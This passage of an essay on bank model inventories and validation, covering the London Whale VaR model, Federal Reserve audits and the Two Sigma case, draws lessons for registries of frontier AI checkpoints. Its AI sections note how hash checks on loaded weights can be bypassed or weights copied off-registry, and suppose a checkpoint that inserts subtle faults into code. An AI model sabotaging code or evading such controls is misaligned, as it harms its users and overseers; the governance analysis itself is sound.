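| Approved with conditions | Work is outstanding, or the model is reliable only within limits | The approved uses, within those limits and until the deadline |
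| Expired | A review is overdue, or the model or its use has changed materially | Nothing, unless someone grants a new exception |

A model can fail validation, so people easily read too much into "validated". Under the FDIC text, banks were to reject a model outright if its faults were too severe to fix within its basic design. Validators would have finished their work on such a model, so a database that records only "validation complete" would show the same entry for it as for a good one.

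Someone with authority approves a model for a particular use, and that decision is separate from validation. Validators may have found that a mortgage-default model works well for setting loan-loss reserves, but that does not permit anyone to price new loans with it. Recording the validators' result and the approved uses in separate fields would be clearer.

Calling a model "safe" is a stronger claim than calling it "validated" or "approved", because safety depends on how much harm an error would do. If a model underestimates losses by one percentage point, the bank is short by $10 million on a $1 billion loan book and by $1 billion on a $100 billion book, although the validation report would be identical. US banking regulators wrote in 2011 that even skilled modelling and robust validation could not eliminate model risk, and they suggested other tools, including limits on use.

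Validation statuses also have to expire. The FDIC text called for a review of each model at least once a year, which could simply confirm the earlier work, and described a full validation at a fixed interval as good practice. The 2026 Federal Reserve text has no annual minimum and lets the frequency vary with the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. A bank that wants its validations to expire now has to write that into its own policy.

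The 2026 text no longer spells out risk-control staff's authority to restrict a model's use, though it still calls for the people who challenge models to have enough standing to "effect any change". Staff also need a practical way to enforce a restriction. A loan officer may never open the inventory, so a note there that a model is "not for investment properties" may have no effect. If the loan software blocks the model from running on such properties, the restriction works even if nobody remembers it.

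### Use before validation

The 2011 guidance accepted using a model before validation if the bank had too little data to validate it, or under a temporary exception with a timeline for completing validation. The 2026 text gives "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason for using a model before validation. It still suggests extra controls but does not mention a timeline.

There is a good argument for allowing urgent use of unvalidated models. If a recession has made a bank's old model of loan defaults useless, a replacement may do less harm even before it is validated. But the business unit that wants the model will usually be the one that calls the need urgent, and once the model is running, that unit has little reason to hurry the validators unless validation has a deadline.

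An exception should therefore specify the permitted use, the extra controls, the person who granted it and the date it ends. It should also specify what happens if the work is unfinished on that date. Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 text covers this last point, which mattered at JPMorgan Chase.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Its chief investment office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, made the trades. One trader in London, Bruno Iksil, held positions so large that others in the market called him the "London Whale".

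The office measured its risk by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. The bank set limits on VaR, and *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019), a teaching case on the episode, recounts that the office exceeded its limit four days in a row in January 2012.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the bank's response in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved an increase in the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million until the end of the month. Staff expected a new VaR model to lower the bank's VaR by then. The model took effect on 30 January, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions.

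JPMorgan's task force explained in January 2013 how the model had passed review. A modeller in the investment office who had never built a VaR model developed it to replace one that the office thought overstated its risk. The bank's independent validators, the Model Review Group, saw that staff ran the model by copying and pasting data between Excel spreadsheets. The group called this process "error prone" but approved the model, with an action plan for the office to automate the calculation by the time the approval took effect. Neither the validators nor the office's risk staff followed up, and the office never automated the calculation.

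The validators also asked for only limited back-testing. The task force found some evidence that the validators had sped up their review under pressure from the investment office, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

One of the spreadsheets had a formula error. To measure relative changes in default rates and correlations, it should have divided each change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. Because the sum is twice the average, the formula halved every relative change it calculated. For example, a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% is a relative change of about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would show about 4.8%.

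The task force thought this error had probably lowered VaR, but it could not tell by how much and did not conclude that the error explained why VaR halved. The office had also designed the new model to give lower figures. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), a trade-press report on the findings, likewise noted that the bank blamed the spreadsheet for only part of its loss.

While reported risk was low, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012, according to the Senate subcommittee. Journalists wrote about the trades in early April, before the bank disclosed any serious loss. That month the bank reported that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. On 10 May, after returning to the old model, it corrected the figure to $129 million.

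Regulators fined the bank a total of about $1.02 billion. In September 2013 the OCC imposed $300 million, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission $200 million each, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority about $220 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission added $100 million in October. Most of this was for failings unrelated to the model, including weak oversight and the way the bank valued and reported its positions. The OCC listed inadequate development and implementation of models among the problems, but these orders don't show what the fine for the model failure alone would have been.

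A correct VaR figure might not have prevented the loss either. The new model removed only one of many warnings, and the traders kept trading despite the others. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits, across several measures, in the first four months of 2012.

### Which field would have flagged it

The best candidate is the list of policy exceptions. The validators had approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it at once. If the inventory had listed automation as an open condition, with a date and a responsible person, that condition would have been overdue on the model's first day in use.

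The record of component models might also have helped. According to the task force, the validators had assumed that one pricing step ran on a vendor's program they had already approved. When they learned that the office was using a program by the same modeller, which they had never reviewed, they let it continue after a limited check. They later discovered that it defaulted to a different pricing method from the one they had approved. The effect on VaR was small, but the discovery led a reviewer to examine the rest of the model more closely.

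Nobody knew the formula was wrong, so no inventory field would have shown it, and someone had to find the error by testing. The FDIC text called for banks to investigate discrepancies between a model and a benchmark, and the old model was an obvious benchmark for JPMorgan. The two models differed by a factor of two on the same portfolio, which needed explaining, but the office had expected a large fall, which made the result easy to accept.

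I would not expect a better inventory alone to have changed the outcome, and the report's record of events supports that doubt.

The validators had already recorded that the process was manual and error-prone. The people best placed to object worked in the office that benefited from the new model's lower VaR figure. The Senate subcommittee found that the bank had also told the OCC about the limit breach and the new model that would lower VaR, and that the OCC questioned neither at the time.

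An open condition is more likely to have an effect if missing its deadline has an automatic consequence. JPMorgan could have made the approval lapse and the old model return unless a named executive signed an extension. The investment office would then have lost its new model by delaying, whereas in practice it faced no penalty. This works only if the bank has a fallback. A bank that switches off its only model for loan-loss reserves has no estimate of them, so each conditional approval should also name the fallback.

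### Checkpoints in use before evaluations finish

A frontier developer faces the same pressure when staff want to use a new checkpoint before evaluators have finished evaluating it. The team benefits immediately, but the evaluation may take weeks. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos widely before its development was finished.

If the developer grants a temporary exception and the evaluators miss the exception's deadline, staff can return to the last checkpoint that passed. This is often easier for an AI developer than for a bank, because the older checkpoint still exists and works as it did.

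Closer monitoring is a weaker substitute for evaluation with frontier AI checkpoints than with bank models. A bank can compare a default model's forecasts with actual defaults and correct the model after modest errors. Monitoring may reveal a checkpoint's dangerous capability only when the model first uses it, and by then the harm may be done. Until the evaluation is finished, limiting what the checkpoint can access is a better control than monitoring.

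The developer should also log what staff do under the exception. If evaluators later find that the checkpoint inserts subtle faults into code, engineers will need to know which files to recheck, because withdrawing the checkpoint will not repair the code it has already written.

Training can continue while a checkpoint is being tested, so the result may not apply to the checkpoint in use when it is reported. Suppose evaluators start testing a checkpoint saved at step 410,000 and report three weeks later that it passed. If staff are by then using the checkpoint from step 460,000, the result is still correct for the earlier checkpoint but does not cover the one in use.

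Evaluators can't repeat every test at every step, so a developer needs a rule for which later checkpoints a result covers. The developer could decide before training that a full evaluation covers later checkpoints only up to a certain amount of further training, and that those checkpoints need the same kind of comparison tests as a compressed copy. Setting the rule beforehand matters because, once a useful checkpoint exists, the team that wants to use it will have a reason to call the extra training minor.

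### Matching the evaluated version to the deployed one

All of this assumes that staff can tell which checkpoint is running. File names are poor evidence, because anyone can rename a file or save a new one under an old name. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the entire contents of a file, is much better. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single bit almost certainly gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

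Evaluators would calculate the hash of the weights they test and store it in the registry with their results. When a server loads a model, it would calculate the hash again, look it up, and run the model only if the hash matches an entry whose status permits that use. Large models are usually split across many files, so the developer would hash each file and then hash the list of those hashes to get one hash for the whole model.

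A matching hash shows that the two sets of weights are identical, but not that the evaluators ran the right tests or that the model is safe for its intended use. A mismatch doesn't show whether the model's behavior has changed, so someone still has to test the new version. Converting the weights to another file format changes the hash even if the model behaves exactly as before, and so does training that removes every refusal.

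A hash of the weights does not cover adapters, standing instructions or permissions, which staff can change without altering the original files. The developer can hash those as well and approve the whole combination. Material that the model reads while it works, such as web pages, changes too often to be hashed and approved in this way.

JPMorgan's spreadsheets would have been hard to hash for a similar reason. Staff regularly pasted in new data, which would have changed the hash each time even if nobody had touched a formula. The bank would first have had to separate the calculations from the data. The task force found that staff had frequently changed formulas and code, and a hash of the calculations alone would have exposed each change. However, the hash would still have matched if the faulty formula was already there when the validators approved the model.

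The check also depends on whoever controls the server. An engineer who can switch off the check, or make the server report an old hash, can run any checkpoint. Some processors make a false report harder by signing a statement of which software they loaded, using a key that the server's operator cannot easily extract. The check still covers only the machines that perform it, so someone who copies the weights to another computer can run them there without the registry receiving a hash.

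## How complete and accurate inventories have been

Blocking unapproved models works only if the inventory it relies on is accurate. No US or UK supervisor appears to have published what share of banks' models is missing from inventories, but a few official reviews and one fraud case show how inventories go wrong.

### Coverage, accuracy and currency

Coverage is the share of a bank's models that are in its inventory. Accuracy is whether an entry matches the model it describes. Currency is whether the entry still matches after the model, its use or the people responsible for it have changed.

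Suppose a bank correctly lists a mortgage-default model in its inventory in January, and its staff start using the model to price loans in September. The entry is now out of date. If the pricing team has also built an unreported spreadsheet that turns default probabilities into interest rates, the inventory has a coverage gap as well, because the spreadsheet is missing from it. Coverage gaps are the harder problem, since a wrong entry at least includes the name of someone who can correct it.

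### How banks check their lists

The easiest check is an attestation, in which each model owner signs a statement once or twice a year that the unit's entries are correct and that it has no unlisted models. Owners are well placed to confirm what a model is for and who uses it. They are unreliable at identifying missing models, because an owner who considers a spreadsheet a tool rather than a model, or would rather avoid validation, can sign in good conscience. A bank will probably find more missing models by tracing each figure in last month's report to its source.

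Scanning software can search for models without relying on their owners' opinions. It searches shared drives for spreadsheets with macros or thousands of formulas, and code repositories for programs that call statistical libraries. Staff still have to decide which of the results are models. A scan also misses anything on a vendor's servers or on a drive it has no permission to read.

Staff can also check the inventory against production systems by tracing each program scheduled to run on the bank's servers, or each figure in a regulatory report, to an inventory entry. This can reveal unlisted models, as well as entries for models that the bank retired years ago. The check finds models that affect decisions today, but it can miss the models that supply their inputs. For example, a loss forecast may have an entry while the house-price forecast it uses has none.

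Internal auditors can test an inventory's accuracy by picking some entries and looking for the models, and its coverage by picking some models they have found in the business units and looking for the entries. The 2011 guidance mentioned this check, but the 2026 text from the FDIC and the other agencies does not, and it discusses auditors only for banks that include internal audit in their model risk management.

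### What US supervisors have published

Examiners see far more of banks' model inventories than the public does, and they report most of their findings in confidence. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Federal Reserve's annual assessment of large banks' capital plans. It found that the Federal Reserve sent each bank its findings in a confidential letter. When the Federal Reserve objected to a plan, it published the bank's name and the general area of weakness, such as internal controls, but not the specific problems. Outsiders can't tell whether missing models contributed to an objection, so the lack of published inventory failures is weak evidence that failures are rare.

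The Federal Reserve's *Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies*, an August 2013 report on how banks estimated the capital they would need in a severe recession, comes closest to a public finding on coverage. Banks with weaker practices could not identify all the models they used for these estimates, and they had not formally reviewed some models, including some with a large effect on the results. The report does not give the number of banks or models involved.

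By then the 2011 guidance was more than two years old. The Federal Reserve could object to these large banks' capital plans, so they had unusually strong reasons to find the models used in those plans. Their inventories were probably no more complete for models that were watched less closely.

Banks with stronger practices kept an up-to-date list of their models and were open about which ones nobody had validated. They restricted the use of those models or checked the results against another model. The Federal Reserve also wanted banks to list "feeder" models, which produce estimates for the models that calculate the final losses and revenues. Feeder models are easy to miss because their results may never appear in a report.

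### The Federal Reserve's own inventory

The most detailed public audit of a model inventory examined the Federal Reserve's own. The Fed runs models to project how large banks would fare in a recession, and its head of bank supervision expected those models to meet the 2011 guidance too.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the model inventory it reviewed did not clearly state what each model was for, when staff had last updated the model, whether it was working properly, or when validators had checked it or planned to (Federal Reserve OIG, 2015). Staff had filled in the inputs and outputs for only some of the models.

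The staff also disagreed about who was in charge of the inventory. An official in the validation unit said that the group overseeing model development had always maintained it alone. A member of that group said the two had maintained it jointly until the 2015–2016 round of tests. The group had no written procedure for the inventory, so nobody had settled how often to update it. The validators planned their work from the inventory but tracked their findings in separate databases. The inspector general suggested the inventory should show which models had open findings.

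The validators also had trouble keeping up with changes. About 85 reviewers from across the Federal Reserve System did the validation part-time over two months, then returned to their regular jobs. Developers could still change a model after that. Several reviewers said they had been unable to check such changes before the model ran, and some had not known about them. The validation unit had found a significantly higher risk of error in models with substantial late changes. It had started to receive a log of late changes, but the log arrived only after the models were in use.

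Some of the validation reports were incomplete too. Nine of the ten reviewers the inspector general interviewed said their work had been limited, for example by a lack of time or late access to data, but only three had mentioned any limitation in their reports. One team had decided not to validate a vendor's model because it was widely used and therefore trusted, and had not recorded that decision. An inventory that listed the model as validated would have been wrong even if it matched the report.

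The Federal Reserve OIG deliberately sampled riskier models, about 16% of the top-level models, so the nine-in-ten figure may not hold for the rest. It mostly examined what the entries and reports contained, and did not report any search for unlisted models. Ten interviews, at two per model, imply a sample of five models and a total of about thirty top-level models. Many banks, which did not write the guidance, have far more models than that to track.

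The following year, GAO also found that the Federal Reserve had documented each of its component models but not how they worked together. Its diagram of the data flows and list of variable names showed where numbers went, but they didn't show how an error in one model would affect the final result. One model, which projected banks' balances, fed directly or indirectly into almost all the others.

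Federal Reserve staff said that the results of the component models could largely be added together, so testing each component was enough. GAO disagreed. The final result was the ratio of a bank's capital to its assets, and some loan-loss models affected both the numerator and the denominator, so their effects could not just be added. An inventory can therefore list every component model accurately and still not give readers enough information to judge the risk of the models combined.

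### Recent evidence from the UK

In 2025, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed how firms govern AI and machine-learning models. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe firms whose inventories contradicted their own policies. For example, a policy might class every machine-learning model as at least medium complexity, while the inventory listed some as low. If the rating determines how closely validators check a model, a model wrongly listed as low gets a weaker check than the policy intended.

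A short program could find this kind of error by comparing each entry with the policy, which suggests that the firms had not looked for it. The slides don't give the number of firms affected. The regulator showed them to 21 firms over two sessions that October, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025), but those may not be the firms where it saw the problem.

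The regulator also doubted that monitoring every six months was enough for models that recalibrate themselves. A model that recalibrates nightly changes about 180 times between checks, and its inventory entry may be wrong for most of that time. The Bank of England slides recommend tracking even the small changes between checks.

Practitioners report similar problems but don't measure them. In October 2025 the consultancy Oliver Wyman brought together heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies. It reported that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how firms classified models and managed inventories, and that firms were unsure who should monitor or own systems that only partly counted as models. The discussion was off the record, and consultancies have an interest in finding such gaps.

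*MRM*, a Risk.net white paper that Moody's paid for, draws on a survey of 79 practitioners. Its published summary describes rapid growth in inventories but does not estimate how many models are missing from them. In a January 2026 letter on the supervision of international banks, the Bank of England told firms with known shortcomings in model risk management to prioritise fixing them, but did not say what the shortcomings were.

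### Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, uses models to predict how securities will perform and to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged it with failing to fix weaknesses in some of those models. Staff could change a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns data into forecasts, without approval.

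Two Sigma employees had recognised the problem by March 2019. According to the SEC, the firm did not address it until August 2023, and in the meantime it had no written policies for dealing with it and did not properly supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models.

In September 2025 the regulator sued that employee, a modeller named Jian Wu. The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that between November 2021 and August 2023 Wu secretly altered at least fourteen models that he had created or helped create. It also alleges that he told the company these models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively copy the forecasts of its other models.

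Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu changed the models' parameters after the company had approved and released them. It also alleges that Wu tested the models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and received inflated pay of about $23 million for one year. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

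The SEC alleges that, as a result, Two Sigma traded in amounts and at frequencies it had not intended, which cost some clients at least $165 million. The company repaid them and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties. The settlement also covered a separate breach of the whistleblower protection rule, so the penalties were not for the model failure alone.

Two Sigma is not a bank, and the charges were not about an inventory. But a list of its approved models would have been seriously inaccurate in a way that coverage checks could not reveal, because each entry would have named a real model with a genuine approval while the company was running something else. More frequent updates might not have helped, since the company would probably have relied on Wu to report changes to his own models.

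Employees began to uncover the scheme in 2023, when they noticed that Wu's models were more closely correlated with other models than they expected, Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported, citing authorities. Wu then allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones, which suggests he could still edit the models after colleagues became suspicious.

Someone therefore had to compare the models' behaviour to find a difference that comparing files could have revealed much earlier. Checking a hash of the approved parameters before every run could have exposed the first change almost at once, provided that Wu could not edit the stored hash.

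### Estimating how many models are missing

A bank can estimate how complete its inventory is without knowing how many models it has, if people who have not seen the inventory compile a second list. Suppose the inventory lists 900 models, and an independent team scans the bank's systems and finds 400, of which 340 are in the inventory. The bank would estimate that its inventory covers 85% of its models, and that it has about 1,060 in total.

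The inventory therefore includes 340 of the 400 models that the scan found, or 85%. If the same share holds across the whole bank, the 900 listed models are 85% of the total:

900 ÷ 0.85 = 900 × 400 ÷ 340 ≈ 1,059

About 159 models are missing from the inventory. The scan found 60 of them, which leaves about 99 on neither list. This estimate comes from a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

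If the scan picked models at random, chance alone could move the coverage figure by about three percentage points either way, which puts the total between roughly 1,025 and 1,095. Models that are hard to find by any method can cause a much larger error. An analyst who keeps a pricing spreadsheet on a laptop has probably not reported it, and a scan of shared drives won't find it. If the bank has 200 such models beyond the estimate, the three counts stay the same, but the true total is about 1,259 and coverage is only 71%.

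The bank can reduce this error by making separate estimates for different kinds of model. The table below splits the same counts into spreadsheets and programs on servers.

| Kind of model | In the inventory | Found by the scan | On both lists | Estimated coverage | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs on servers | 700 | 300 | 285 | 95% | 737 |
| Spreadsheets | 200 | 100 | 55 | 55% | 364 |
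| All models as one group | 900 | 400 | 340 | 85% | 1,059 |

The separate estimates add up to about 1,100, roughly 40 more than the single estimate, which was too low because both the owners and the scan were more likely to miss spreadsheets. The bank can also use the separate estimates to decide where to search next, but they still can't account for files that no scan can reach.

Poor matching, by contrast, makes the estimated total too high. If 20 of the 60 apparently unlisted models are in the inventory under different names, coverage is 90% and the total is 1,000. The method also counts every model equally. The missing models might all be minor calculators, or they might include the one used to set the bank's loan-loss reserves, so a bank should also calculate coverage separately for its most important models.

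### Whether checkpoints are easier to find

Full checkpoints should be much easier to find than spreadsheets. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Training one requires a large job, which the scheduling software logs. A developer can compare its registry with those logs, its stored files, and records of which weights its servers have loaded. The *SLAI T-Rex* pipeline writes a manifest beside each output, so a scan of its outputs could flag any large set of weights without one.

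Software can also search for models in use. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that reads the traces AI applications already send to monitoring services, such as which model a program called, and automatically registers any undocumented AI system. The system would have read-only access and would not collect source code or the text of prompts. The paper argues that these traces provide a more complete and up-to-date inventory than any list kept by hand. That is plausible for products, because engineers need the traces to fix faults, but a researcher who loads a checkpoint for a short experiment may not send any traces.

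Several things would still escape these checks:

- **Copies on other clusters.** A scan can recognise an exact copy by its hash, but only on machines it can read. If someone copies a checkpoint to a rented cluster or a partner's servers, the registry still lists the checkpoint, so coverage looks perfect, but the entry for its location is wrong.
- **Small adapters.** An adapter with a thousandth as many weights as the trillion-parameter model takes up about two gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. An engineer may be able to train one in a short job on a few processors and store it among ordinary files.
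- **Merged models.** Merging needs no further training, so the training logs may show nothing.

The coverage estimate can also be too high if the scheduler creates the registry entries automatically and its logs supply the second list. The two lists will match almost perfectly, but both will leave out anything that staff made outside the scheduler. Bills for computing time would make a better second list, because the finance team has to account for every processor-hour, including those that match no registered checkpoint. Even then, the few hours used to make a small adapter could easily go unnoticed.

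A developer can test how well a scan finds small files by planting some. If testers hide 20 harmless, unregistered adapters where staff might keep them and the scan finds 12, the developer knows that the scan misses about 40% of such files. Comparing two lists that both omit these files would not reveal this.

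## What inventories cost

Staff can add a model to an inventory in minutes if they have the facts at hand. The larger expense comes afterwards, because a listed model usually needs documentation, an independent validation, monitoring while it is in use, and another validation a few years later. Banks that complain about the cost of inventories mostly mean this later work.

Listing models has running costs of its own. Someone has to chase owners for missing details and look for models nobody has reported. In a survey by ProSight (2026), a US association for people who manage risk at financial firms, 62% of institutions said they canvass the whole firm every year to find new models and check the list. In *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023), which ProSight published under its old name, RMA, 65% of the 53 firms had software for managing model risk, and they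 used it most often for the inventory.

No public figure appears to separate the cost of listing from the cost of what follows.

### The available figures

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published a cost-benefit analysis in June 2022, when it consulted on its principles for model risk. The analysis is six paragraphs long and contains no sum of money, staff number or inventory size. The regulator expected both one-off and continuing costs, with the highest at firms that had no framework for model risk. The benefits it expected were better pricing, better business decisions and a lower chance of a future financial crisis, but it gave no figures for these either.

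Surveys are the next best evidence, but their publishers are mostly consultancies, vendors and trade bodies with services to sell. RMA (2024) surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks, and found a mean of 175 models per bank. The biggest banks raise that mean, so a typical bank probably has fewer. For banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Deloitte (2025) reported averages of 58 models at small banks, 132 at medium-sized banks and 365 at large ones. *Model Risk*, a 2026 study of 44 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, reports the widest range, from between 25 and 74 models at some banks to between 2,500 and 4,999 at one of the largest US banks. Part of the difference is real, and part arises because banks define a model differently.

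Estimates of inventory growth conflict. *The evolution of model risk management*, a 2017 article by McKinsey, which advises banks on the subject, put growth at large institutions at 10 to 25% a year. McKinsey's *Scaling analytics across financial services*, which draws on a 2022 survey of 27 North American banks, reported that US inventories had grown by about 31% since 2021. One reason was mergers, which enlarge a bank's inventory without adding models to the industry.

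More recently, Moody's reported in *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking* that every bank it surveyed had added models over two years, and that 17% of investment banks had grown their inventories by more than half. Moody's sells software for managing models. Its 79 respondents came from at least three kinds of bank, so the 17% probably represents only a few people. Deloitte found that inventory sizes had been stable since 2023. Its finding is somewhat more believable because a consultancy has more to gain from reporting growth, but it covers a slightly earlier period.

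Validation work can grow even when the number of models in an inventory is stable. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* (2026), based on a survey of banks in the region Deloitte covered, reports that the number of validations rose by over 10% in a year. About 80% of the banks expected more models to need validation the following year.

The available data on staffing are better than the data on spending. In the 2024 RMA survey, banks with over $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people validating models and wanted 18 more. At an assumed $200,000 per person, a team of 115 would cost $23 million a year. That excludes model developers, who outnumbered validators two to one at the median firm in RMA's earlier survey. Developers would be building models anyway, but they spend some of their time writing documentation and answering validators' questions, and the surveys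 do not measure how much.

The only spending figure from consultancies is hard to interpret. McKinsey's 2017 article describes a global bank whose capital budget for models rose from €7 million to €51 million in four years. That budget presumably includes building models, so the increase can't be attributed to inventories or validation. McKinsey also doesn't name the bank, and it used the example to show how much money better management could save.

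### Materiality tiers

Richard Whiting, a partner at the consultancy 4most, argues in Consultancy.eu's *The evolving economics of model risk management in financial services* (2026) that banks focus too much on headcount. In Whiting's view, the workload depends on the bank's policies for what counts as a model, how to rank models, and how often to validate them.

Banks contain costs mainly by sorting their models into materiality tiers, usually three to five, according to how much depends on each model. A model's tier determines how closely and how often validators check it.

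Under the 2026 US guidance from the FDIC and the other agencies, a model's materiality depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the business the model's output affects, which a bank can measure by the size of a loan portfolio, for instance. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help meet regulatory requirements generally rank higher. The US guidance treats complexity separately, as part of a model's inherent risk, whereas in the UK it affects the model's tier. Seven of the 26 respondents to the UK consultation found the draft rules on tiers too prescriptive. In response, the Prudential Regulation Authority let firms choose how to measure complexity, though they still have to measure it.

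The table below shows how much validation times and intervals differ by tier. The times are averages from McKinsey's *Model risk management 2.0 evolves to address continued uncertainty of risk-related events*, published around 2022, and the intervals are the most common answers in RMA's 2024 survey.

| Tier | First validation, US | First validation, Europe | Repeat validation, US | Repeat validation, Europe | Common interval |
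|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest risk) | 12 weeks | 20 weeks | 7 weeks | 11 weeks | 2 years |
| 2 | 6 weeks | 13 weeks | 5 weeks | 6 weeks | 3 years |
| 3 | 4 weeks | 9 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 5 years |

RMA found that banks' models divide almost evenly into high, moderate and low risk. Suppose a US bank has 175 models, a third of them in each tier, and follows the table. Its repeat validations then add up to about 350 weeks a year:

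175 ÷ 3 × (7 ÷ 2 + 5 ÷ 3 + 4 ÷ 5) ≈ 348

If the bank gave every model the seven-week validation every year, the total would be 1,225 weeks, so the tiers save about 70%. These figures measure elapsed time, not labor. A Tier 1 validation probably occupies more people, which would make the saving in wages even larger. McKinsey estimated in the 2017 article that setting priorities saves 30% of validation costs. The lower figure is plausible for banks that already did less for their minor models.

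Banks can avoid the whole cost of validation for their lowest-risk models. About 30% of the institutions that ProSight surveyed don't validate these models. The 2026 guidance lets a bank keep models it judges immaterial on the list without validating them. The bank may simply identify them, monitor their performance, and watch for conditions that would make them matter more.

Banks have been slower to cut work than the tiers allow. Just over 80% of RMA's respondents formally reviewed their moderate- and low-risk models every year, even though most validated them much less often. Banks have complained about such reviews, as in a 2026 Risk.net article titled *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*.

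Tiers also give owners a new way to avoid scrutiny. An owner who can't pass a model off as a tool may still get it into the bottom tier and avoid nearly as much scrutiny. The Bank of England found that some firms had rated machine-learning models lower than their own policies allowed. Whether or not those firms were trying to avoid scrutiny, the finding shows that ratings need checking too.

A good inventory can recover some of its cost. McKinsey describes a large institution that found its analysts had individually built hundreds of cash-flow models, with no differences that mattered to the business. The institution merged the models and saved a significant sum, which would have been hard to do without first comparing them. Better records also speed up validation. In McKinsey's 2017 survey, 76% of respondents said incomplete or poor submissions from developers were the biggest obstacle to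 validating models on time.

### Relief for small banks

When the FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, it set a general threshold of $1 billion in assets. A bank crossed it after reporting at least that much in four consecutive quarters.

A bank with a few billion dollars in assets might own a handful of models, all bought from vendors, and still feel obliged to validate each one every year. The OCC acknowledged this in a bulletin of 6 October 2025. People had read the "fixed interval" for full validations in the 2011 guidance as a year, so even small, simple banks did them annually, or set up their own modelling teams in case a vendor's model failed, whether or not their risks justified it.

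The OCC told banks with up to $30 billion in assets that they did not have to validate models annually. It also promised not to criticise a bank solely for the frequency or scope of its validations if the bank had chosen them reasonably. It said it would repeat the message to its examiners, which suggests that examiners had contributed to the belief that annual validation was required.

The April 2026 guidance raised the threshold for FDIC-supervised banks thirtyfold, to $30 billion. A $5 billion bank that was covered in March was generally no longer covered in May. The OCC and the other agencies made an exception for smaller banks with significant model risk, either because they have many complex models or do business that a traditional community bank does not.

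The UK regulator had proposed a different kind of relief in 2022. Its smallest firms would have kept a full inventory and sorted their models into tiers, but would have applied the principles on development, validation and fixes only to models that were both complex and important to the business. The regulator expected these firms to have few such models or none, so the proposal would have spared them most of the expense while keeping the inventory. The proposal never took effect because the regulator had not settled its definition of a small firm when it published the final policy, so it left such firms out.

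The British proposal is the better template for a checkpoint registry. A threshold based on company size exempts small developers from listing any of their models, however capable, even though only testing costs need limiting.

### The argument over the 2011 guidance

In April 2025 the Bank Policy Institute called for repeal of the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7. It objected to delay at least as much as to expense. In a letter to the White House that October, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025), it said outdated supervision was holding up tools for managing fraud and other risks. This kind of delay is itself a safety risk, because the old fraud detector stays in use while the new one is held up. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), answering the same government request for comments, wanted officials to clarify how the existing guidance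 applied to banks, non-banks and their suppliers.

Validation is probably a smaller part of the delay than the lobbying suggests. McKinsey's survey of 27 banks found that a model could take 15 to 18 months to get from idea to use. A first validation of a Tier 1 model in the US took about 12 weeks, less than a fifth of that time. The rest went to stages such as getting access to data, building the model and testing it for deployment. The nine-month delays the Institute reported were a maximum and applied to generative or adaptive AI, which validators had less experience checking.

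Heads of model risk management at US banks largely wanted to keep the guidance. According to Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*, they valued consistent supervision and audit. Their budgets and standing also depended on the guidance, while the Institute's members stood to save money without it. When the agencies replaced the guidance, banks welcomed the chance to concentrate on the models that mattered, but one model risk executive described "mass confusion" in Risk.net's *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’*.

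Defenders of the spending can point to the losses that model errors cause. McKinsey's 2017 article mentions an institution that lost several hundred million dollars because a coding error distorted the data passing from its risk model to its investment process. If such a loss is $300 million, the hypothetical $23 million-a-year validation team would pay for itself by preventing one every 13 years.

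It is unknown whether validators prevent that many. Almost 90% of RMA's respondents said their reviews had found problems with models, which shows that the reviews are more than a formality. But a problem can be anything from a missing page of documentation to a wrong formula, and the survey results don't include how much money the findings saved. JPMorgan paid for independent validators, and they approved the model with the faulty spreadsheet.

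The industry's complaint is well supported for minor models and small banks, since the OCC conceded much of it. Assessing the broader claim that the whole regime cost more than it was worth would require figures for total spending and losses avoided, which neither side has produced.

### An example with 2,000 checkpoints

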